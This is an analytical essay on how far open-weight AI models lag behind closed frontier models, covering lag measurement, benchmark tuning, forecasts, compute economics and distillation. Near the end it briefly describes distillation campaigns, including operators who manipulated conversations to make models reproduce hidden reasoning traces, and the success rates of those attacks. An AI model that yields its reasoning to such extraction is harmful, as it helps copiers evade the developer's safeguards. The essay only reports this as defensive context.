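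The evidence is weaker than the small probability suggests. The fall around closed releases and the gap between the two kinds of release are fairly robust, but the rise around open releases is hard to distinguish from the general trend in several of the tests, including one limited to 2023 and 2024. There are 47 periods of 31 trading days in about three years, so an average day falls within about two of them, and the regression has to separate their effects by assuming that they add up. The method also assumes that release dates are unrelated to anything else that moves interest rates.

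It is also hard to believe that model releases, many of them minor, moved the US government's borrowing costs as much as the estimates imply. Multiplying the estimate for closed releases by 24 implies that they lowered the 30-year yield by three to four percentage points in total, while open releases raised it by roughly three. Long-term yields averaged only about 4.25% in 2023 and 2024.

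## How far open models trail closed ones, and who predicted it

Dickson and Kokotajlo argued about open models that trail the best closed ones by a year. By one measurement, the best open model was 93 days behind on 3 December 2026. Other measurements from 2026 range from just over one month to ten months, because analysts use different tests and counting methods.

### How to compute a lag

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated the 93-day lag from the score of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI published on 4 November. The model scores 337 on the Progress Index, a scale of general capability from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The first publicly available closed model to score that high was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, on 1 September, so Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out. A month later,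 no better open model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

In general, if the best open model at time *t* has a score of *S*, and a closed model first reached *S* at time *T*(*S*), the lag is

*L*(*t*) = *t* − *T*(*S*).

The lag grows by one day every day until a better open model comes out, and then it drops. Suppose a new best open model appears every 90 days and is always 64 days behind on release. The lag then climbs from 64 days to 154 before each drop. Averaging the lags at release gives 64 days, but averaging the lag over every day gives 109.

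The lag also depends on which date counts as the open model's release. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*) and promised the weights for 4 November. Using the October date would give a lag of 52 days.

An open model can also catch up with several closed ones at once. In 2024, TIME reported that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had taken about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4. Raschka puts the same model only 71 days behind, and counting back 71 days from its release gives the release date of GPT-4o. Both figures are right because they measure the lag behind different closed models. Raschka counts only the lag behind the newest model matched, while a study that averages over all levels of capability also counts the lags behind older models and so tends to find a longer average lag.

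Scores rarely match exactly, so analysts also have to decide what counts as the same level. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) placed Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3, announced on 16 July 2026, between two OpenAI models. The lag is 5.3 months counting from the weaker model, released on 5 February, and 4.4 months counting from the stronger one, released on 5 March. Raschka always counts from the stronger model, which gives the shorter lag. scaling01 prefers to draw smooth trend lines through the best American and the best Chinese models and measure the distance between them, which gave 6.1 months.

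### Looking back and looking forward

All of these figures are backward-looking lags, which measure how long ago closed models were as good as the best open model. A forward-looking lag is the time an open model will take to match the best closed model. On 3 December the best closed model was Claude Fable 5.2, with 368 points on the Progress Index, and nobody will know its forward-looking lag until an open model scores 368.

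The two lags are equal only if open and closed models improve at the same rate. Suppose closed models lead by *G* points and gain *g* points a month, while open models gain *h*. Then the lag is

*G* / *g* looking back, and *G* / *h* looking forward.

On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's scale of general capability, scaling01 estimates that Anthropic's models were gaining 25 points a year and Moonshot's 13.8. At those rates, if Anthropic led by eight points, it would have passed Moonshot's current level just under four months ago, and Moonshot would need seven months to reach Anthropic's current level.

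Most published lags are backward-looking, because measuring them requires no forecast. But a forecaster who wants to know how long a new ability will stay with a few companies needs the forward-looking lag. So does the earlier calculation of how long the world of *AI 2027* would be exposed to a dangerous ability. OpenBrain's progress accelerates sharply in that scenario. If open developers didn't speed up as much, the wait for an open copy could be much longer than the four-month backward-looking lag that Epoch AI measured.

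### One scale from many tests

A single benchmark is useful for only a year or two, because at first nearly every model fails it and later nearly every model passes. To compare models over a longer period, analysts borrow a method called item response theory from school examinations. They assume that a model has a capability *C*, and that a benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*. The model's expected score is then

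1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

A model whose capability (*C*) equals the benchmark's difficulty (*D*) scores 50%. The slope (*a*) determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. A computer searches for the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best reproduce all the known scores. The models don't all have to take the same tests, as long as the tests overlap enough to link them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes such a method. The ECI uses item response theory, and so does the Progress Index, according to Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends*.

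ECI points have no meaning by themselves, but when Epoch AI launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. By that rule, a model eight points behind can handle tasks about a third as long.

### What the measurements found

In October 2025, Epoch AI measured how far open models trailed closed ones at each level of the ECI. On average they were 3.5 months behind, which its headline rounds to three. The estimate is uncertain, since its 90% confidence interval runs from just over one month to just over five. The lag disappeared in the summer of 2024, when Llama 3.1 405B was statistically level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It returned in September, when OpenAI released o1-mini.

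Epoch AI repeated the exercise in May 2026 and found an average lag of four months and an average gap of eight ECI points. This time it took the best open model on each day from 1 January to 28 May and measured the lag back from that day. The new figure therefore includes the waiting time between open releases and leaves out some of the older gaps, so the increase from three months to four may not be a real change.

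Both figures depend on a generous rule about ties. For the second, Epoch AI randomly resampled its benchmark scores many times and recalculated the ECI each time. It counted an open model as level with a closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples. If the open model needed a higher score outright, the lag would be six months instead of four.

Another analysis from 2026 examined 17 benchmarks separately. It set thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and measured the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open model doing so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 crossed the same ones 4.3 months later. Across about 110 such gaps, open models were four to six months behind on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the eight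 private ones, whose questions are not publicly available. On both kinds, the lag was shortest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since.

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, divides the history of language models into three eras, because each benchmark reflects what models could do when it was new. Each era begins when a closed model does something new, and the report measures how long open models take to match it. In July 2024, Llama 3.1 405B matched GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had come out nearly 17 months earlier. An updated version of R1 matched o1-preview, the first reasoning model, after 8.5 months. Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5, which Cloutier and colleagues treat as the first reliable agent, after 4.8 months.

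They conclude that the catch-up time halves with every era, but three eras are weak evidence of a trend, and the figure for the third depends on which model is taken as its start. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did better than Opus 4.5 on the same tests, and open models needed six months to pass it. The catch-up time also covers only the first model of each era. By the time an open model matches it, the leading developers have released newer ones. In the latest era, OpenAI and Anthropic together released a new model every 51 days on average.

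Mozilla measured the lag in task length. It fitted trend lines to METR's time horizons and found open models about 4.4 months behind in September 2026. Closed models' time horizons double every 5.5 months, so in 4.4 months they grow by a factor of

2^(4.4 / 5.5) ≈ 1.74.

Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February 2026, has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person about 12 hours. An open model 4.4 months behind it would have an even chance of completing one that takes about seven hours.

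The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported the longest lag for a single recent model. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model from April 2026, on nine benchmarks and found it about as capable as GPT-5, released eight months earlier. OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro, on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. So GPT-5.5 would solve more than nine in ten of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time.

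yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, found a much shorter lag for the same model. This analysis used the Intelligence Index, which is Artificial Analysis's main ranking and a different scale from the Progress Index. The lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and reached its lowest point, 2.2 months, with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Disagreements of this size are common:

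| Open model | Shorter lag | Longer lag |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | None, on the ECI | 16 months, for the level of the first GPT-4 |
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | 4.3 months, on the Progress Index | 8.5 months, when an updated version matched o1-preview on SemiAnalysis's tests |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 2.2 months, on the Intelligence Index | About 8 months, on CAISI's tests |
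| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 1.2–1.6 months, on the Intelligence Index | 4.4–5.3 months, on a preliminary ECI score |

### Tuning to the test

Developers know which public benchmarks customers look at, and they can train their models on similar tasks. Test questions can also end up in the training data by accident. Either way, the score rises more than the model's general ability does. Closed developers do this too, but the gap between results on public and private benchmarks suggests open developers do it more.

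DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, looked about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old, on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report. CAISI had fixed its list of benchmarks in advance and included two that are not public. On SWE-Bench Verified, a well-known public test of software engineering, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74% and Opus 4.6 scored 79%. On PortBench, a private test that CAISI built in which a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language, they scored 44% and 60%.

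Tuning is probably not the whole explanation. Models of different ability score close together on easy tests, and Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 90% on three of CAISI's public mathematics tests. Private tests may also understate what open models can do, because testers often use an outside host to keep the questions from the developer, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. CAISI avoided this problem by running DeepSeek V4 Pro on chips it rented and checking that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's published scores. It still found a lag of eight months, in line with the private half of the 17-benchmark analysis. An open model's lag on unfamiliar problems is therefore probably closer to eight months than to four.

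Cloutier and colleagues have a similar impression from daily use. Kimi K3 scores higher than Claude Fable 5 on their tests, but they still prefer Fable 5 for their work. They attribute this partly to the better software around Fable 5 and partly to the limits of benchmarks.

### Narrow tests

An index can also mislead because of what it leaves out. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot published results. But scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic work, and none tested long documents, cyber skills or serious mathematics. On FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

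The Intelligence Index had a similar bias. By scaling01's count, agentic tasks and short programming problems made up 58% of it at the time. Open models have improved fastest at programming, so an index with this much programming makes them look close to closed models.

Open models are further behind on other tasks. In Mozilla's comparison, Kimi K3 leads at building web pages but trails Fable 5 by 92 Elo points on professional office work, which means graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time. When models had to find several facts in a text of a million tokens, Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 41%. Epoch AI found open models about seven months behind at reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, a task developers have probably not trained for much, and almost as far behind on cyber tasks.

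A forecaster who cares about one ability should therefore use the lag for that ability. For example, a forecast of when a free model will replace a paid one for building websites can use a lag close to zero.

### Models that labs have not released

The lag is measured using models that outsiders can test, but labs have models before they release them. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026. Anthropic gave it to selected organizations on 7 April and released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. scaling01 estimates that Fable 5 is within a point of Mythos Preview on the ECI and suspects that it is a smaller model distilled from Mythos Preview.

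On 1 December, Amazon published the weights of Ergo, a model that had reached Fable 5's level on the Progress Index. This was 175 days after Fable 5's public release. If Mythos Preview was as good as Fable 5 from the start, it was also 238 days after the first outside users got access to a model that good, and 280 days after Anthropic's own staff did.

Open developers also finish their models before publishing them, but the delay is probably shorter because they do less safety testing. Delays at closed labs are not new. Cloutier and colleagues note that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release in 2023. If the delay stays about the same, it makes every measured lag too short by a similar amount but doesn't distort the trend. If the delay grows, open models can seem to be catching up when they are not. In July 2026, scaling01 suspected that closed labs were holding back their best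 models for longer because the legal position was unclear.

The public release date is the right one for forecasting what customers or criminals can get, but the earlier date is better for forecasting AI research inside the labs, which is what the equations behind *AI 2027* describe.

### Scoring the predictions

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) expected some AI labs to pull ahead because labs had stopped publishing their best techniques, which newcomers could previously copy. He wrote that open source "will have a much harder time competing." He gave no number or date, so we can check only whether open models fell further behind.

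When he wrote this in June 2024, the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI's research at the time. Every general measurement since then has given a shorter lag. The first test of his reasoning also counted against it, because OpenAI kept the method behind o1-preview secret and DeepSeek still published a comparable model and its method within five months. But the lag on the 17 benchmarks has grown since January 2025, most clearly on the private ones. He was also right that labs near the frontier could fall behind, as Meta did with Llama 4 in 2025. His prediction about open models was wrong for 2025 but could still come true.

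Llama 4 also disappointed people who expected open models to gain on closed ones. TIME's 2024 article suggested the lag might shrink if Meta released Llama 4 openly. Meta did, and the lag shrank, but because of DeepSeek. Zuckerberg's forecast that Llama would lead the whole industry from 2025 was less accurate.

The most precise prediction, which was partly a joke, came from Dborin (2026) in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*. In about June 2026, a chart circulating on Twitter showed the lag on the Intelligence Index shrinking steadily from the summer of 2024. Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, extended a straight line through the points to zero, which gave the date in the title, then did the same for 18 of Artificial Analysis's benchmarks. The lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, but in most other areas it had grown moderately.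 The average line was almost flat, at just under five months.

*How far do open weights trail the frontier*, a post from the same month, redrew the Twitter chart with ECI scores. The two charts differed noticeably, and the post's author called the sudden fall at the end of the Twitter version weird.

On 3 December the lag was 93 days on Raschka's measure. The straight-line forecast was therefore three months too low, and the flat-average forecast was a little under two months too high. The only major open release that week was Amazon's Ergo, which was nearly six months behind.

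The straight line did better on the index it came from, at least for a while. When Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared in October, Willison reported that it scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. No open model had ever come so close to the top. But by 4 December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put the model 11 to 12 points behind the leaders.

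One can't score the line properly on this index, because Artificial Analysis kept changing the tests in it. The June charts used version 4.1, and Raschka lists the current version as 5.0. Claude Fable 5 scored 60 in June, but its successor scored only 53 in October, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 55 to about 47 between October and December. Raschka therefore measured the lag on the Progress Index, which puts old and new models on one scale.

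By Mozilla's figures, open models' time horizons double every 3.9 months and closed models' every 5.5. If both rates continued, open models would catch up about 11 months after September 2026. Dborin's result is a good reason not to rely on that date.

In July 2026, scaling01 projected from the trend in ECI scores that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview around 7 March 2027, 11 months after its launch. The trend for Moonshot alone gave 23 December 2026, with a 90% interval that began on 7 November. The forecast is still open, but these dates may be too late. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released on 4 November, scores higher than Fable 5 on the Progress Index, and Fable 5 is close to Mythos Preview on the ECI. If an ECI score confirmed that Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Mythos Preview, the lag would be about seven months.

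According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), American officials and AI executives took comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind, until Kimi K3 appeared in July. Since most of the best open models are Chinese, these were in effect estimates of how far open models trail closed ones. Kimi K3 trailed by less than that on all three general indexes, by between one and five and a half months. But the estimates agree with CAISI's figure of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and CAISI's private tests are harder to tune models for.

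Prediction markets add little because none seems to have resolved a question about the general lag. Manifold's *Will open-source AI remain at least one year behind proprietary AI?* runs until 2030 and has stood at 75%, but few people have traded on it. The question comes from the blog of Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. According to traders' comments, he put the gap at one to two years. One trader objected that the gap had not exceeded eight months since mid-2023, citing Llama 2 as a match for GPT-3.5, Llama 3.1 for an early GPT-4 Turbo, and R1 for the models of September 2024.

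### Which way the errors ran

Forecasters erred in both directions, mostly in line with their outlook. Aschenbrenner and Alexander, who concentrate on the leading labs, expected open models to be further behind than they turned out to be. Zuckerberg, who was promoting an open model, overestimated how well they would do, and extending a straight line on the Intelligence Index gave the same error. The State of AI Report correctly predicted in 2024 that an open model would beat o1, so an accurate forecast was possible at the time. These are only a handful of predictions, and several are too vague to score exactly.

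The critics' claim that forecasters get the lag wrong therefore has some support, but the size of the error depends on how the lag is measured. Alexander's lower figure of one year is three times Epoch AI's average of four months, but only a few months longer than the eight to ten months found on private benchmarks. Adding the three and a half months between Anthropic's first internal use of Mythos Preview and the public release of Fable 5 brings the private-benchmark lag to about a year. *AI 2027* had an open model matching OpenBrain's best public model within about eight months, which is twice Epoch AI's average but close to the private-benchmark figure.

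## Will the gap last? Compute, copying and the choice of measure

Developers of open models have stayed within months of the leaders while using far less compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese open-model developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Whether the lag stays short depends on how such developers make up for having less compute and whether they can keep doing so.

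Epoch AI considers three ways that developers with less compute could try to narrow the gap with the leaders: inventing better methods, replicating the leaders' methods, or training on the outputs of the leaders' models. Each works only if it helps those developers more than it helps the leaders. If a new algorithm doubles everybody's efficiency, a developer with a tenth of a leader's compute still has a tenth of the leader's effective compute.

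### Inventing and replicating

A shortage of compute encourages developers to find more efficient methods. DeepSeek, for example, found a way to reduce the memory a model needs while it runs, and a form of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) that uses less compute. A small developer can also take more risks, because it loses less when a training run fails.

But testing ideas takes compute too, and AI companies spend more of their compute on experiments than on anything else. Some inventions, such as the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, also save more compute at larger scales. The leaders can also pay more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after allowing for the lower cost of living in China. Epoch AI concludes that invention probably favors richer companies, noting that Google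 and OpenAI came up with modern language models, the laws that relate compute to performance, and reasoning models. But it concedes that this list of inventions is weaker evidence than it looks, because the inventors may not have needed much compute.

Developers have replicated some AI advances within months. In 2021 a small academic team used limited public information to come close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months. Its version scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, against 90% for the original. After OpenAI announced o1, several developers released reasoning models within months, some of them trained with several times less compute. Knowing that something can be done persuades others to work on it.

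A developer that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leaders would advance during that time. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, which they probably wouldn't do if they could copy finished methods. The leaders copy too, and open developers make this easy by publishing their work. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers were building products on Chinese open models by July 2026. Inventions by open developers can therefore speed up the whole field, as critics of lab-centered forecasts argue, without bringing open models closer to the leading ones.

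### How much distillation helps

Epoch AI finds that distillation, or training one model on another's answers, offers the best case for catching up, though it calls the evidence patchy. DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's open Qwen models on answers from its own R1. Ordinary pre-training would have needed several times as much compute to reach the same score on a test of difficult science questions, and more than a hundred times as much on a mathematics test. The difference suggests that the saving depends heavily on the test.

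The savings are smaller in broader comparisons. Olmo 3, a fully open American model, beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as much text, but distillation was only part of its method. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they are distilled from, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time.

Distillation also needs little data. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples of roughly 5,000 tokens each, or four billion tokens in total. MiniMax allegedly had at least ten million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude. If each exchange averaged 10,000 tokens, that would be at least 100 billion tokens, enough to noticeably improve a model's post-training.

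A small student model can't learn everything from its teacher, however. On a mathematics competition where R1 scored 79.8%, a student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Distilled models also tend to do better on the tests their developers had in mind than on others. Leading developers can also withhold their best models from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, thinks distillation is becoming less relevant because post-training now depends more on a model's own trial and error than on a teacher's answers.

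Epoch AI guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold without closing it. If distillation cut the compute a developer needed by a factor of four, for instance, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would perform like one with two-fifths. Epoch AI thinks that even using all three routes, developers with so little compute probably can't compete at the frontier, though a breakthrough as large as reasoning models could change that.

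There is more evidence of how much copying goes on than of how much it helps. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), a February post that Epoch AI took into account, accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), published in September, goes further and describes distillation as the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement".

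The agencies don't quantify the benefit, and release dates limit what some of their examples show. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in January 2025 and GPT-5 in August, so GPT-5 could have helped only with a later version. They also say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public only 37 days before Moonshot announced Kimi K3, so these data probably entered late in training, after Moonshot had built most of the model by other means.

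Anthropic's own experiments come closest to measuring how much distillation helps a copier. The most valuable data for a distiller are a model's reasoning traces, the working it writes out before it answers. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report on the experiments, reports that a student model trained on the full traces of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-Bench Verified, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. Hiding the full traces therefore lowered the student's score by 8.6 points on this test. The total effect of distillation would be the difference between a distilled student's score and the score of the same student trained without Claude's help.

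The size of that effect also matters for the future lag. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides Chinese capabilities into a homegrown part and a part derived from American models, chips and expertise. If American labs slowed down, a developer that mainly copies would have less to copy and would slow down too, while one that relies mainly on its own work would catch up. A forecast that keeps open models a fixed number of months behind the frontier therefore assumes that every open developer mainly copies.

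### Cheaper training helps the leaders too

Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain why such falls in cost need not help the followers catch up. They adapt their argument from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which made a similar point about training data.

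Suppose a developer invests *i* dollars in training compute and gets a model with performance

*p* = *f*(*i*).

Better chips and algorithms raise *f* every year. A given performance then needs a smaller investment, so more people can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. But a given investment also buys higher performance, which they call the performance effect, and whoever invests most still gets the best model. A new ability therefore reaches the largest investor first, then mid-sized companies and finally individuals, by which time the largest investor has something better.

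The leaders have also raised their spending. GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. By 2023, however, OpenAI had reportedly spent up to $100 million on GPT-4, about twenty times the figure for GPT-3.

Pilz and colleagues describe exceptions in both directions. Followers catch up when performance has a ceiling. For example, programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, and a bigger budget now improves accuracy very little. But when people compete directly, as in high-speed trading or a lawsuit, someone with even a tiny lead can win most of the reward.

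The argument also assumes that people can use only the models they train themselves. Anyone can download published weights without paying for training, so one well-funded company can give everyone a model that few could have afforded to train. Whether the lag lasts therefore depends on which models well-funded companies publish, as well as on what poorer companies can build.

### Why a bigger budget might stop mattering

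Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that even a developer with a fixed budget will eventually come close to the leaders. They measure performance by loss, which is a model's average error in predicting the next token of a text, so lower is better. Loss falls with effective compute *C* roughly as

*L* = *A* × *C*^(−*α*) + *L*₀,

where *A* and *α* are constants and *L*₀ is the error that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. Since *α* is small, each further reduction takes much more compute than the last.

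Both developers benefit from better chips and algorithms, which multiply their effective compute by *g* every year. The frontier developer also increases its spending, which multiplies its effective compute by a further *k*. If both start at *C*₀, the gap in loss after *t* years is

*A* × (*g*^*t* × *C*₀)^(−*α*) − *A* × ((*g* × *k*)^*t* × *C*₀)^(−*α*).

In an example where *A* and *C*₀ are 1, *α* is 0.154, *g* is 4.2 and *k* is 4, the gap is about 0.15 after one year and 0.24 after three, when it is near its peak. The growth rates are close to the ones Gundlach and colleagues use, but the sizes of the gaps have no meaning outside the example. After ten years the gap falls to 0.10, although the frontier developer then has about a million times as much effective compute as the follower. The gap shrinks because the leader has little avoidable error left, while the follower is still reducing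 its own.

In this example, the follower is catching up when the gap is measured in loss but falling further behind when it is measured in time. Its effective compute grows about half as fast as the leader's on a logarithmic scale, so after ten years it has the compute that the leader had after five. It is then five years behind, and the lag is still growing.

Open developers such as Moonshot have not fallen behind at nearly this rate, because they have raised their budgets too. The fixed budget in the formula is more typical of a university group, so the formula gives a pessimistic estimate for companies like Moonshot.

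Gundlach and colleagues offer mixed evidence. On a leaderboard of commercial models, models costing between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens moved much closer to the best models at any price. But this is a gap in what people can afford to run. For the gap in training, they had only parameter counts as a rough guide to compute, and by that measure the gap appeared constant or growing. They also warn that their reasoning may fail for models that learn by trial and error instead of imitating human text, and in contests where an opponent looks for weaknesses.

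### Measures that have no ceiling

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, ask which other measures would show the same convergence. The group includes all three authors of the earlier paper. They call a measure "meek" if the gap between a faster-growing and a slower-growing developer always shrinks to zero in the end, and "mighty" if it doesn't. Let *P*(*C*) be performance with effective compute *C*. For a meek measure,

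*P*(*b*^*t* × *C*₀) − *P*(*a*^*t* × *C*₀) → 0

as *t* grows, whenever *b* is greater than *a* and both are greater than 1.

They prove that every measure with an upper limit is meek, assuming that more compute never makes performance worse. Both developers' scores rise toward the same limit, so the gap between them shrinks to zero. Any test scored from 0 to 100% is therefore meek, whatever it tests.

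A measure with no upper limit and reasonably regular growth is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log *C*, which itself grows extremely slowly. If performance is log *C*, the gap is *t* × (log *b* − log *a*), which increases every year. If performance is log log *C*, the gap settles at log(log *b* / log *a*) and never closes. A third theorem shows that these results still hold if compute grows as a power of time instead of exponentially, though convergence then takes longer.

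The choice of measure matters because the same ability can have both kinds. Suppose a task consists of *n* independent steps and a model gets each step wrong with probability *ε*. The longest task that it completes half the time has about

*n* ≈ 0.69 / *ε*

steps. A model that makes an error in one step out of 100 can manage 69 steps, and one that makes an error in one out of 1,000 can manage 693. Their success rates on a single step are 99% and 99.9%, which most users would never notice, but one can do jobs ten times as long.

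Fogelson and colleagues apply this to METR's time horizons. They assume that a frontier developer and a fixed-budget developer were level when GPT-4 came out in March 2023, that the frontier's time horizon doubles every seven months, and that the other developer follows the same path at 55% of the speed. Their constants give these results:

| | March 2028 | March 2033 |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon, frontier | 37 hours | About 14,000 hours |
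| Time horizon, fixed budget | 2.6 hours | 67 hours |
| Success on four-hour tasks, frontier | 87% | 99.9% |
| Success on four-hour tasks, fixed budget | 41% | 92% |

Over these five years, the gap on four-hour tasks falls from 47 percentage points to 8, while the ratio between the time horizons grows from about 15 to more than 200. The figures are stylized, and actual time horizons have grown faster than this.

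The right measure depends on what the user wants from the model. A programmer who checks an agent's work every few hours will eventually find the cheap model good enough, but one who wants to hand over a year-long project will always want the best. In chess, the cheap option is already good enough for someone who only wants to beat people, because a cheap smartphone can now beat any human. A stronger program would be of no use to that person, even though it would still beat the phone.

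Some dangerous abilities, such as guiding a novice through the key steps of making a weapon, have a threshold of this kind. Others, such as how many targets a hacker can attack or how fast, have no obvious limit.

### What a fixed lag means when progress speeds up

Many forecasts keep the lag constant in months. To see what that implies, suppose the frontier's time horizon doubles every *D* months and open models trail by *L* months. The frontier model can then handle tasks

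2^(*L* / *D*)

times as long as the open model can. Mozilla's figures, a doubling time of 5.5 months and a lag of 4.4 months, give a ratio of 1.74. If time horizons doubled every month, the same lag would give a ratio of about 21.

| Doubling time | Lag of 4.4 months | Lag of 8 months | Lag of 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 1.7 | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| 3 months | 2.8 | 6.3 | 16 |
| 1 month | 21 | 256 | 4,096 |

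Kokotajlo's remark that a year's delay makes a model irrelevant thus applies to the bottom row, where the length of tasks that AI can do doubles every month. At that pace, a year-old model would barely be comparable to the newest one. At the pace of recent years, a year-old model can do tasks between a fifth and a quarter as long as the newest one can, and would still be very useful to most people.

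A large ratio between the time horizons of the newest model and an older one makes the older one irrelevant only if its effects depend on that comparison. The older model would lose most contests against the newest, and few customers would choose it for the most demanding work. But someone who needs a 12-hour task done can use an open model 4.4 months after the leading model can do it, whatever the doubling time. If the lag stays constant, faster progress also makes open models improve faster. With a doubling every month, next year's open model would have a time horizon about 4,000 times as long as this year's. It would be much weaker than the leading developer's model, but still far more dangerous than any open model today to people whom the leading developer's systems didn't protect.

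### Why developers release or withhold weights

Open models also depend on companies continuing to publish weights despite the lost revenue. Nvidia gains when more people run AI on its chips, whoever made the model. That helps explain why it has invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, an American startup that published its first open-weight model, Beam, in October 2026 (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). After DeepSeek's success with R1, Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models and published the weights of ERNIE 4.5.

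Publishing a model probably loses the most revenue when the model is near the frontier, since customers would pay most for it. Catching up can therefore give a company a reason to stop publishing. Alibaba has published most of its models since mid-2024 but kept the best ones closed, and Meta did the same with Muse Wonder. Moonshot, by contrast, published Kimi K3.1 Pro after selling access for only 12 days. If more companies followed Alibaba, open models would trail by at least as long as those companies held back their best models, even if their researchers caught up with the leaders.

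Competition among open developers may also reduce their number. Lambert, who builds open models at the research institute Ai2, says that users adopt only a few of the most successful models. He expects many small and mid-sized developers to move into a niche or find another way to make money. Fewer companies would then develop open models at the frontier, and each company's decision to stop releasing its models openly would matter more.

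Governments can discourage the use of open models more easily than they can restrict the supply. By mid-October 2026 the United States had not banned Chinese open models. Bills in Congress would keep them out of federal agencies and the military, and one bill would also cover models derived from them by fine-tuning, distillation or quantization. Such laws could make American companies that sell to the government avoid Chinese models, but they wouldn't stop developers in China from publishing them.

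### Blocking the copiers

Leading developers have begun to defend themselves against distillation. OpenAI found a campaign, begun in early July 2026, whose operators manipulated conversations to make models reproduce their hidden reasoning (*Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*). In OpenAI's own tests, such attacks succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra (O’Shei, 2026, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*).

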